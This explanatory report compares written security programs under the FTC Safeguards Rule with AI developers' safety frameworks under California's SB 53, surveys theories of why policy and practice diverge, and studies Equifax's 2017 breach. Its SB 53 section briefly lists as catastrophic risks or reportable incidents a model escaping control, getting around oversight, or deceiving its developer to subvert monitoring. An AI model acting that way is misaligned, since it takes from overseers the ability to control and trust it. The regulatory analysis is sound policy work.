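# Paper compliance: when written security programs and AI safety commitments differ from practice

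## Written security programs and the laws that require them

A written security program is the set of documents that describe an organization's security risks, rules and safeguards and name the people responsible. US law has required many financial firms to have one since 2003. Firms with programs have still suffered large data breaches, sometimes because nobody followed the program. Since January 2026, California has similarly required the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks from their models. How closely conduct matches the document matters in both fields, and the security field has a much longer record.

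A written security program might require administrators to patch critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours. (A patch is a software update that closes a known flaw.) To check whether the company follows this rule, a reviewer needs to know who decides which flaws are critical, which administrator is responsible for a server that three departments share, and whether the 48 hours start when the software maker publishes the patch or when the security team forwards the notice. Someone other than the administrator also has to check the work afterwards. A closed work ticket doesn't prove that the flaw was fixed. A scan of every machine on an up-to-date inventory, repeated after the deadline, is much better evidence. Equifax, the US credit reporting company, issued a 48-hour patching order in 2017, and the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission or FTC (2019), alleged that the company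 never followed up to see that employees had obeyed it.

### The parts of a program

A usable list of parts comes from the Safeguards Rule, the FTC's regulation for financial firms. In its guide to the rule the FTC sets out nine:

- a "Qualified Individual" who runs the program, either an employee or an outside provider whom a senior employee supervises;
- a written risk assessment, with criteria for judging threats, which the firm repeats periodically;
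- safeguards against those risks, including access limits, encryption, multi-factor authentication, logs of user activity, and disposal of customer information within two years of its last use in serving the customer;
- testing, by continuous monitoring or else by a yearly penetration test (an attempt to break in) plus scans for publicly known flaws every six months;
- staff training;
- supervision of service providers, through contract terms and periodic reassessment;
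- revision of the program as the business and the threats change;
- a written incident response plan, with roles, lines of authority and a post mortem;
- a written report to the board, at least once a year.

Some of these parts are easier to fake than others. A competent consultant could produce the risk assessment and the incident plan at a desk in a few weeks, whereas access limits and logs exist only if people maintain them every day. The board report must include an overall assessment of whether the firm complies with its own program, but the Qualified Individual who makes that assessment also runs the program.

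### Two kinds of gap

A control is a specific safeguard that someone can test, such as the 48-hour patching rule. A statement like "We take security seriously" doesn't qualify, because no test result could contradict it.

Auditors assess both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of a control. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if people followed it. Suppose the patching rule applies only to machines on the company's inventory, and the inventory omits the servers that came with a recent acquisition. Staff could follow the rule and still leave those servers unpatched, so the design is faulty. Operating effectiveness is whether people followed the control throughout a period, not just in the week before the audit. To test it, an auditor might pick thirty critical alerts from the past year and compare the time of each alert with the time the patch was installed.

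An organization has a policy-practice gap when it does not do what it has written down, for example, when a rule gives administrators 48 hours to complete a task and they take three weeks. It has a means-ends gap when it follows its policy but does not get the protection it intended. For example, a company may require new passwords every 90 days, and its employees may all comply by adding one to the number at the end of the old password. An attacker can guess the new password.

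The two problems call for different remedies. More supervision would help the company with the slow administrators but not the company with the password rule. A reviewer who checked only whether practice matched the written program would report no problems at the company with the password rule.

### The FTC Act, the Safeguards Rule and consent orders

No general federal statute requires every American company to have a security program, so the FTC has relied heavily on the FTC Act's ban on deceptive and unfair practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. In security cases, it usually bases a deception claim on a public promise, such as a line in a privacy policy about "reasonable" safeguards. Even if a company promised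 nothing, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The ban on deception covers a gap between policy and practice only if the company has told the public something. An internal patching rule that no customer saw is not a representation to customers. The ban on unfairness can apply even when a company's staff followed every rule, if the rules were poor enough and people were harmed.

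The Safeguards Rule goes further and requires the program itself. It implements part of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial firms, and covers financial businesses that no other regulator oversees under that act. These include mortgage brokers, payday lenders, tax preparers, retailers that issue their own credit cards, and car dealerships that lease vehicles for more than 90 days, according to the text in force in August 2026 in the eCFR's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2002), the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulation. Each business must "develop, implement, and maintain" a written program with safeguards appropriate to its size and complexity, its activities, and the sensitivity of its data. Because the rule requires firms to implement the program, a firm that writes an excellent one but doesn't carry it out is in violation,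 even if it never promised its customers anything.

The FTC amended its Safeguards Rule in 2021 to add more concrete requirements and in 2023 to require firms to report breaches. Since May 2024, a firm has had to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without authorization. Unauthorized access counts as acquisition unless the firm has reliable evidence to the contrary. Firms that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of the rule's provisions.

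FTC cases usually end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company, often for 20 years. The company accepts the terms without a trial and usually without admitting the charges. The FTC ordinarily cannot seek a civil penalty for a first violation of the general ban on deceptive and unfair practices, but it can seek one for a violation of a consent order. Some settlements, including Equifax's, instead go through a federal court and have the force of law once a judge signs them. Either way, the terms in a data-security case typically require a new written program, even when the company neglected its previous one. Outside assessors review the new program, and the company risks fines if it doesn't comply.

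### Frontier safety frameworks and SB 53

The nearest equivalent to a written security program in AI is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. These frameworks were voluntary at first. Twenty companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and legislatures then borrowed from what the industry was already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds four obligations in all of them: to have a framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them.

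California made the practice compulsory with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which also had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

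A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten matters. Four concern the models: the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the review of both before release or extensive internal use, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Four more concern the organization: its use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), response to incidents and internal governance. The other two are how the developer draws on existing standards and when it updates the framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage,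 in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

The developer must review its published framework every year and, after any material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it must release a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Those summaries stay confidential. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the public documents. If it does, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns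 allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks, either. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so its ban on deception is less strict than the FTC's.

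Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

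A developer has 15 days from discovery to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The thresholds for reporting are high. A developer whose model weights are stolen has no duty to report under the first category of incident until somebody is injured, whereas a lender that loses 500 customers' unencrypted records must report the loss even if nobody is harmed.

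Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." Under the last provision, a company violates the law when its practice departs from its written policy. Even for the smallest company in this category, the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although some of the duties apply to them too. SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger.

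Accounts of California's 2026 legislative session describe new laws alongside SB 53 rather than changes to it. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session, highlights two AI auditing statutes, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered persons may not perform the audits it covers. SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final text.

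### How far the comparison holds

Security programs and AI frameworks are alike in the ways that matter most here. The company writes the document itself, under a law that leaves it much of the choice about how to comply. Both the Safeguards Rule and SB 53 require the company to carry out what it writes, and a company that misdescribes its practice to the public risks a lawsuit in either field. AI frameworks are in one respect easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can read a frontier framework today and compare it with what the developer does. Security programs are mostly internal, so the public learns what was in them after a breach, if at all.

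The likeness is weaker for controls. Security specialists have had decades to settle on measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, which a regulator can write into a rule and an outsider can test. AI developers have far fewer agreed measures of this kind. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to thresholds and mitigations but sets no minimum for either, so it does little about the means-ends gap. It is strict about the policy-practice gap, but the effect depends on how precise a developer's commitments are. A developer that commits to a precise safeguard can be fined for missing it, while a competitor that promises to "consider appropriate measures" has promised almost nothing that it could break.

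Sources disagree about how serious this fault is. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the statute against ten governance principles and finds only partial or vague alignment. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make in carrying out the law. The speed of change is a good argument against writing the safeguards into statute, but it does not show that developers should be free to write vague ones.

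AI frameworks are also often conditional. Unlike the patching rule, which applies to every critical flaw from the day the company adopts it, a typical framework commitment applies only if a model reaches a certain level of capability, such as the ability to give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer usually tests for that level and decides whether the model has reached it. If the developer tests badly or late, the commitment may never take effect, and the developer would then have complied with the wording of its framework while leaving the risk unmanaged. An outside reviewer would therefore need to examine the capability test before examining the safeguard.

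Finally, there is much less evidence about SB 53 than about data security. The FTC has brought data-security cases for more than two decades, and its complaints describe in detail what companies did and failed to do. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The Office of Emergency Services will not begin its annual summaries of reported incidents until January 1, 2027, and those will be anonymized.

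## Why organizations write policies they do not carry out

Researchers were studying the gap between official rules and daily work long before any law required a security program. Most studied schools, hospitals and employers. They disagree mainly about whether such a gap requires pretense. Some think organizations write rules for show, while others think a gap can develop even when everyone means well.

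### Rules as a source of legitimacy

The most influential explanation comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which addressed why organizations have so much formal structure if it does not control the work. Field researchers kept finding that employees broke the rules and that many decisions had no effect. These findings conflicted with the theories of the time, which held that organizations create offices, policies and programs to coordinate complicated work.

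Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations write policies they do not carry out in order to appear legitimate. People share ideas about what a properly run organization contains, such as a personnel department or a safety program. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take them for granted whether or not anyone has checked that they work. An organization that adopts them gets loans and funding more easily, and one that does not looks negligent. For example, a building's owner needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. Similarly, economic forecasts that nobody reads can still help managers show investors that they followed prudent procedures if a plan fails. A written risk assessment could help a company in the same way after a breach.

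The rules an organization adopts can be hard to follow in practice, because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources conflict. Refusing the rules would lose the organization support, and admitting that they don't match the work would destroy the legitimacy it wanted. Meyer and Rowan think the stable solution is decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure but letting the work depart from it. Managers delegate to professionals, set goals so vague that the organization can't fail to meet them, and avoid collecting data on results. They also make inspections ceremonial, since holding the work closely to the rules "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency." Boards, accreditors and government agencies often go along with this, because accepting credentials at face value is easier than inspecting.

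Later writers call it symbolic adoption when an organization takes up a practice mainly to look legitimate and changes little in its daily work. Meyer and Rowan call the confidence inside such organizations "in no way fraudulent." Committed employees often keep things running through informal arrangements that the rules do not allow. An auditor may therefore learn very little from a sincere security chief who says the program works.

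Meyer and Rowan expect organizations to decouple policy from practice mostly where outsiders cannot judge results. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but a lawsuit cannot easily discredit a high school graduate. Security seems more like schooling than car manufacturing, because a company with poor defenses may go years without a breach while a careful one is breached next week. Outsiders therefore judge companies by their documents instead.

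The article, however, offers six theoretical propositions and no measurements. Later research also suggests that organizations do not always exaggerate. Brandtner (2021) compared a survey of nonprofits' management practices with the text of their websites. Professionalism and evaluation restrained exaggeration, but mismatches were still frequent, and ratings led organizations to downplay their management practices in public.

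### Compliance without protection

Pressure for accountability has grown since 1977, and organizations find it harder to maintain a policy they don't carry out when somebody asks for proof. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that researchers have therefore been wrong to focus on the gap between policy and practice, because the gap between means and ends is both more common and more consequential.

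In means-ends decoupling, an organization carries out a policy that has no demonstrated link to its goal. Bromley and Powell expect staff in such organizations to spend their time monitoring these activities, while the internal structure grows more complex, one reform follows another, and resources drift away from the organization's main purpose. A company with a useless password rule might set up a committee to track compliance, buy software for the committee, and later reorganize it, while its passwords remained as easy to guess as before. Bromley and Powell base their argument on a review of existing research, so their description of means-ends decoupling as "more prevalent" is a judgment about the literature and not a count of organizations.

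In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, which covers voluntary sustainability standards, Wijen (2014) expects means-ends gaps especially where practices, causes and results are hard to observe. He adds that detailed, uniform rules make compliance easier to secure but can stop people from adapting to local conditions in the ways that would achieve the goal. A regulator who closes the policy-practice gap with a strict checklist may therefore widen the means-ends gap. Frontier AI, which has few agreed safety measures, looks like one of these opaque fields.

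### What courts and regulators reward

Meyer and Rowan treat law as one source of expectations among several. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that influence also runs from companies to the law, a process she named legal endogeneity. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law’s False Promise*, retells her theory in six stages, using the employment discrimination law on which she built it:

1. A legislature passes a vague law, such as a ban on discrimination that does not define the word.
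2. Lawyers and personnel staff decide what the law requires, and treat it as a matter of avoiding lawsuits.
3. They create policies, training, complaint procedures and diversity offices.
4. Employees' complaints go through these in-house channels, where people who work for the employer interpret the law.
5. The company uses the channels to fend off claims, and employees come to see the existence of the channels as progress.
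6. Judges accept the same structures as evidence that the employer obeyed the law.

By the last stage, the court is applying a standard that companies invented. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge inferred nondiscrimination from an employer's compliance structure without examining whether it was adequate. Deference rose over the period and was most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the judge had to rule on something unobservable, such as an employer's intent.

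Using the same data, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. Deference may not have decided those cases, because a judge who already favored the employer might cite its complaint procedure as further support. The rise over 35 years is harder to explain this way. Krieger and colleagues also think that some structures have an effect. In earlier research they review, hiring and promotion goals that organizations were accountable for increased the number of women and minority managers, whereas diversity training and networking programs did little.

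Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, puts more weight on financial incentives. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, adopted in 1991, a judge multiplies a convicted company's base fine by a factor between 0.05 and 4. An "effective" compliance program could cut the fine by up to 60 percent. A company can copy the visible features of such a program, which are a code of conduct, training, a reporting channel, monitoring and a senior person in charge, and a court has trouble telling afterwards whether they worked. Companies that profit from breaking the law can therefore buy protection cheaply. Honest companies have to pay for the same features, because the law treats companies without them harshly. Krawiec adds that lawyers and consultants benefit from the demand.

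From 1994 to 2001, only two organizations received a lighter sentence for having an effective program, which seems to count against Krawiec's argument. She replies that most of the companies sentenced were small and often could not afford a program, while large ones used theirs to negotiate settlements or pleas. Her reply is reasonable, but it means the 60 percent figure is a poor guide to what a program was usually worth.

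She reviewed the evidence and found only three large studies that tested the structures the guidelines recommend. None showed that they deterred illegal conduct. In one, companies with more of these structures had more willful and repeat violations of workplace safety law, and the researchers suspected that the structures were for show. But companies already in trouble with inspectors also have more reason to adopt a program, so I don't think the correlation proves bad faith.

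Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers, privacy staff and vendors, and found the same process in privacy law. His clearest example is the privacy impact assessment, which is supposed to identify dangers to the people whose data a company holds. Much of the industry guidance he read treats it as a way to protect the company from fines. He grants that this can help, because a possible penalty of 4 percent of global revenue gets executives' attention. But a company that cares only about its own exposure can file the assessment as a paper trail and change nothing. Waldman also describes privacy officers who work hard on rules that never reach the product because the engineers put speed and efficiency first. Some of his interviews were with a small group at two industry conferences, so they illustrate the process but don't measure how widespread it is.

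The same could happen under SB 53. The law sets no minimum safeguards, so courts could treat whatever the largest AI developers write first as the standard for the rest.

### The price of getting caught

Krawiec gives two reasons why a company might choose a program that doesn't work. Managers may gain from misconduct while others bear most of the losses, or breaking the rules may be profitable because penalties are low or detection is unlikely. The following example illustrates the second reason with invented numbers.

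Suppose that skipping a control saves a company $2 million a year, and that exposure would cost it $20 million in penalties, lawsuits and lost customers. If *p* is the yearly chance of exposure, skipping pays on average when

*p* × $20 million < $2 million, or *p* < 10%.

Now suppose that a breach or an employee's complaint would expose the company in 4 percent of years. With no auditor, skipping the control is cheaper than complying. A strict auditor has a separate 25 percent chance of finding and reporting the missing control, which raises the total chance of exposure to 28 percent (1 − 0.96 × 0.75). The expected cost of skipping is then $5.6 million, so the company does better to comply. A lenient auditor with a 5 percent chance of reporting it raises the total to only 8.8 percent. The expected cost is then $1.76 million, which makes skipping $240,000 a year cheaper than complying. The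 company therefore gains from having a lenient auditor, which is a good reason to worry about who chooses and pays auditors. Researchers have tested auditors' incentives in randomized trials.

A paper program can also reduce the cost of exposure. If it cut the whole $20 million by 60 percent, the break-even chance would rise from 10 to 25 percent. (This overstates the effect of the sentencing guidelines, which reduce only a criminal fine.)

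The example treats the company as one person, although the manager who saves the $2 million may have left before anyone discovers the problem. It ignores harm to customers that never costs the company money. It also considers only average outcomes. A company that skipped the control for ten years with the lenient auditor would have about a 60 percent chance of exposure at least once, and a cautious board might reject that risk even though skipping the control saves money on average.

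Nobody knows the real chance of detection, *p*, either. The US Sentencing Commission considered basing corporate fines on a deterrence formula but gave up, partly because it lacked reliable data on this chance. Most importantly, the example assumes that somebody decided to skip the control.

### Gaps that nobody planned

Organizations often end up with policies they do not carry out without anyone having decided that they should. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. It found that companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, the gap could be either deliberate or unplanned.

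Lack of capacity is the most obvious cause. A clinic with one computer technician may adopt a template that assumes a security team, and the technician will fall behind even if the clinic's director is sincere. Studies that Krawiec cites link low profits and financial pressure to corporate violations. This fits the capacity explanation, but it also fits deterrence, because a company short of cash has more reason to want the $2 million.

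Old and unmapped systems make policies hard to carry out even in rich companies. Servers that came with an acquisition may be missing from the inventory. Other machines run software that its maker no longer updates, or that cannot be updated without breaking a billing system. When following an update policy would stop billing, most administrators will break the policy.

Gradual drift from written policy is harder for insiders to notice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' rubber seals that the design did not allow for. They analyzed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made the damage look more normal, and they judged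 the next flight against that new baseline. Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule. A security team could similarly come to treat an alarm as normal after it has sounded a hundred times without consequence.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the former US Army officer Scott Snook describes a related process he calls practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for the worst case. On ordinary days the rules seem clumsy, so each unit adapts them to its own work, and nothing goes wrong because the units rarely depend on one another. When they do, each unit acts as if the others were still following the written rules. Snook uses practical drift to explain how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. The helicopter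 crews were using the wrong identification code for the area and a different radio frequency from the fighters.

Unlike symbolic adoption, drift does not require an audience. It is dangerous because other people still rely on the document. A security team that believes the 48-hour patching rule is being followed, for example, may decide it doesn't need extra monitoring. But Vaughan and Snook both worked backwards from disasters. Many organizations presumably drift for years without one, so accident investigators never study them.

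### Different predictions, different remedies

| Explanation | Where to expect a gap | What should narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Organizations under pressure to have a program, whose results outsiders cannot judge | Checks on daily work and results instead of documents |
| Legal reward | Fields where courts or regulators give credit for having a program | Credit only for programs that someone has tested |
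| Means-ends | Diligent organizations in fields where causes and results are obscure | Measuring protection, and changing rules that fail |
| Deterrence | Companies with high savings, low penalties or lenient auditors | Likelier detection and costlier exposure |
| Lack of capacity | Small, poor or overstretched organizations | Money, staff and simpler rules |
| Unmapped systems | Old companies and those that have made many acquisitions | Inventories and replacement of old systems |
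| Drift | Units with burdensome rules and a long run without accidents | Watching the work, then enforcing or rewriting the rule |

The first columns overlap too much to show which explanation applies. A struggling hospital with a neglected program could fit nearly every row, which makes it hard for researchers to identify symbolic adoption in hospital data. The remedies distinguish the explanations better. If the gap closes after fines rise, weak deterrence probably contributed to it. If an overstretched clinic responds to higher fines only with better paperwork, it needed a second technician. An inventory would help a company that has lost track of its servers, but not one that already knows which servers it has neglected.

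These theories explain why an organization might not follow its own policies, but they don't show how common this is. An explanation of why a company might ignore its own patching rule could be correct whether one company in a hundred does so or ninety. Measuring how common the gap is requires comparing documents with practice in organizations that were not selected because they had already failed.

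## Equifax: a patching policy and what happened to it

In 2017 hackers took personal data on about 147 million Americans from Equifax. The breach led Congress and regulators to examine the company's policies, audits and emails. Their reports let readers compare the written patching policy with what employees did, almost day by day.

The most detailed account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* (2019). The subcommittee's staff reviewed more than 45,000 pages of documents and interviewed the managers who ran security and information technology (IT). *Data Protection* (2018), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has more on the attack itself but relies largely on what Equifax and its consultant told the auditors.

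### The policy and the 2015 audit

Equifax had no separate policy on patching until April 2015, when its chief security officer introduced one. The company's lawyers said a 2013 security policy had a section on the subject, but Equifax did not give that document to the subcommittee. The 2015 policy gave IT staff 48 hours from a patch's release to install it if it was critical, 30 days if high-risk, 90 days if medium-risk and a year if low-risk. Each deadline came with an alternative, "or in timeframe agreed with Security." Equifax has since acknowledged that it should have patched the flaw behind the breach within 48 hours.

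Equifax's internal auditors tested its patching within months. On October 28, 2015, they reported more than 1,000 known vulnerabilities of medium or higher risk on about 1,150 machines that outsiders could reach, and more than 7,500 of high or critical risk on about 22,000 internal machines. About 75 percent of the external vulnerabilities and 93 percent of the internal ones were over 90 days old. The Senate subcommittee's summary overstates these findings by describing all 8,500 vulnerabilities as more than 90 days overdue. The audit's percentages imply that only about 7,700 were over 90 days old, let alone 90 days overdue.

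The auditors counted the backlog in August, so most of it dated from before the policy or from its first two months. That makes it better evidence of how Equifax patched before it had a written policy than after. More revealing is the company's response to the audit, in which managers accepted five findings and set target dates for most of the repairs.

| Finding in 2015 | Promised repair | Position in 2017 |
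|---|---|---|
| Staff missed the policy's deadlines | Automated tools by December 31, 2016 | Tools only partly in place in March |
| No complete inventory of machines and software | Action plan ending June 30, 2017 | Still no complete inventory in late July |
| Staff patched only after a warning from the security team | Routine patching by December 31, 2016 | Routine in some business units only |
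| An "honor system" for confirming patches | Central tracking | A tracking system that did not alert managers to overdue flaws |
| Deadlines ignored how important a server was | Stricter rules for high-risk systems by December 31, 2015 | No policy change that the chief information officer knew of |

Nobody repeated the audit. In August 2017 the head of internal audit told the chief security officer that his team had "not done a formal follow-up." Two security executives told the Senate subcommittee that the number of open vulnerabilities naturally fluctuated, or meant little unless one knew what kind they were. They had a point, but the director of the vulnerability team described the backlog as "a couple years' long." Some of it was hard to clear because, according to an internal document from August 2017, Equifax could not fix its patching problems without moving old applications to current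 software, which carried a significant risk of disrupting operations.

Many of Equifax's security policies mentioned consequences for employees who broke them, but the subcommittee found no case in which the company had imposed any. The chief information officer, whose department installed the patches, called patching a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down" from him.

### The alert and the scan

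On March 8, 2017, US-CERT, the federal team that warns companies about security flaws, published an alert about one in Apache Struts, free software that many companies use to build web applications. The flaw let an outsider run commands on a server, and the government's vulnerability database gave it the maximum severity score of 10. Working attack code was already online. On March 9, Equifax's vulnerability team forwarded the alert to more than 400 employees and told those responsible for Struts to patch it within 48 hours. Under Equifax's policy, the 48 hours had already begun when the patch was released.

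Equifax used Struts in its online dispute portal, where consumers challenge errors in their credit reports. The portal was part of a system that dated from the 1980s. Its lead developer knew that it ran on Struts but was not on the mailing list. The developer's senior manager was on the list but did not forward the message. Equifax also expected developers to sign up for warnings from software makers themselves, but the lead developer had not signed up with Apache.

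One of the 400 recipients replied. An employee in Spain wrote on March 14 that his office used two versions of Struts, neither of them on the list of vulnerable versions, and asked whether he had understood correctly. He had, but a colleague pointed out that Apache no longer supported either version and that both had other flaws several years old, past the policy's one-year limit for even the lowest risks.

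Equifax officials told GAO that unidentified people had already scanned the company's systems on March 10, found the portal's vulnerable server, got in and confirmed that they could run commands. They took no data. The theft began on May 13, in what Equifax describes as a separate incident. A patch installed on time would have closed the flaw nine weeks before the theft began.

On March 14, three days later than planned, the security team installed rules to block attacks on the flaw, and the rules stopped a significant number of attempts that day. The team also scanned the network for vulnerable copies of Struts but found none. The FTC alleged that the scanner was badly configured, and Equifax's deputy security chief explained that it had not searched the subdirectory containing Struts. With a complete inventory, the team could have pointed the scanner at the right place or noticed that a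 known Struts server was missing from the results.

Under Equifax's procedure, a clean scan meant that somebody had installed the patch or there was nothing to patch. The vulnerability team discussed Struts at its monthly meeting on March 16 and mentioned it again in the April slides. Unfixed flaws did not carry over from one month's slides to the next, and the July slides did not mention Struts.

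### Eleven weeks inside the network

The attackers spent about 11 weeks in the network before anyone noticed. Equifax had a device that inspected web traffic for signs of an attack, but it needed a valid digital certificate to decrypt the portal's traffic, and the certificate had expired. The Senate subcommittee dates the expiry to November 2016, eight months before Equifax replaced the certificate. GAO and the FTC put the lapse at about ten months, and the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts it at 19 months. By all of these accounts, the device could not inspect encrypted traffic throughout the attack. This may also be why the blocking rules of March 14 did not protect the portal.

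Equifax relied on the IT employee who looked after each application to manage its certificate. The House Oversight Committee counted more than 300 certificates that the company had let expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. The company had funded certificate-management software around 2016 but had barely begun to install it. On the evening of July 29, 2017, staff replaced 74 certificates, including the portal's, and almost immediately saw suspicious traffic to an internet address in China. They took the portal offline the next day.

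Other weaknesses determined how much the attackers could take. Employees had saved unencrypted usernames and passwords in a shared file store. The attackers used these to move from the three databases connected to the portal to 48 unrelated ones, according to GAO, and ran about 9,000 queries, far more than normal business would need. Equifax did not limit the number of queries and had no tool to detect changes to the portal's files. It also had not segmented its network, that is, divided it so that someone who breaks into one part cannot reach the rest. The Senate subcommittee calls the lack of segmentation a conscious decision to put efficient operations ahead of security.

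Equifax patched the portal in August, nearly five months after the alert, and told the public about the breach on September 7.

### Breaking the rule and writing it badly

Equifax's patching control failed in its design as well as its operation. The company broke its 48-hour rule, but employees could have followed it only if they already knew that the portal ran on Struts. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the missing inventory made the rule "useless." The auditors had already found in 2015 that the patching controls were "not adequately designed."

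The scan is a clearer example of a means-ends gap. The security team was responsible for confirming patches by scanning, and it did so, but the procedure let it treat a clean result as success. The team could therefore do its job as written and still leave the portal vulnerable. The lack of segmentation wasn't disobedience either, since the company had chosen to do without it. The certificates are harder to classify, because employees had a duty to renew them and often didn't, but Equifax also lacked a working system to tell anyone when one had expired.

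The deadline may have been unrealistic, too. Mandiant, a security firm, told the subcommittee that a company with an up-to-date inventory would ideally install such a patch within 72 hours. Equifax had given itself 48 hours and had no such inventory. The federal database listed 2,165 vulnerabilities as critical in 2017, nearly six a day. Few companies use all the affected software, but each has to find out which vulnerabilities apply to it.

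Responsibility for the work was also split between the security department, which wrote the policy, and IT, which carried it out. The chief security officer reported to the chief legal officer. *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* (2018), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says this arrangement contributed to an "accountability gap." The two departments kept separate lists of the company's applications, according to IT World Canada's *Congress report*. The former security chief later said that, because the scans were clean, she had assumed IT had installed the patch. The former information chief said that checking was the security team's job.

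Little of this looks like symbolic adoption. The security chief asked for the policy because she was worried about not having one, internal auditors tested it, and the company paid for a new scanner. The director of the vulnerability team recalled that staff were "typically pretty good" about meeting the 48-hour limit after urgent alerts. He may be right, but the subcommittee found no evidence that Equifax tracked whether staff completed patches. Unmapped systems are a better explanation than symbolic adoption. Equifax kept buying other companies and connecting their systems to its own. One former manager thought this might have delayed updates to any inventory.

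### Experian and TransUnion

The other two national credit bureaus, TransUnion and Experian, learned of the same flaw in the same week, so they are the closest available comparison. Equifax had the strictest deadline of the three, and a reviewer who read only the patching policies might have ranked it first. TransUnion allowed a week for emergency patches and between two weeks and a month for critical ones, and Experian allowed at least 15 days.

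The Senate subcommittee found that Equifax differed from its competitors, TransUnion and Experian, mainly in the work that supported the patching deadlines. Both competitors kept inventories and used software to confirm that patches were in place. TransUnion scanned all its known machines every week and Experian scanned its external network daily, whereas Equifax scanned once a month. TransUnion's security chief said that standard scanners were widely known to have trouble detecting Struts, but his staff reviewed the results by hand and used the inventory to find out whom to call. Experian hired a specialist firm, which found an exploitable server in a scan on March 16, and Experian disconnected the server from the internet.

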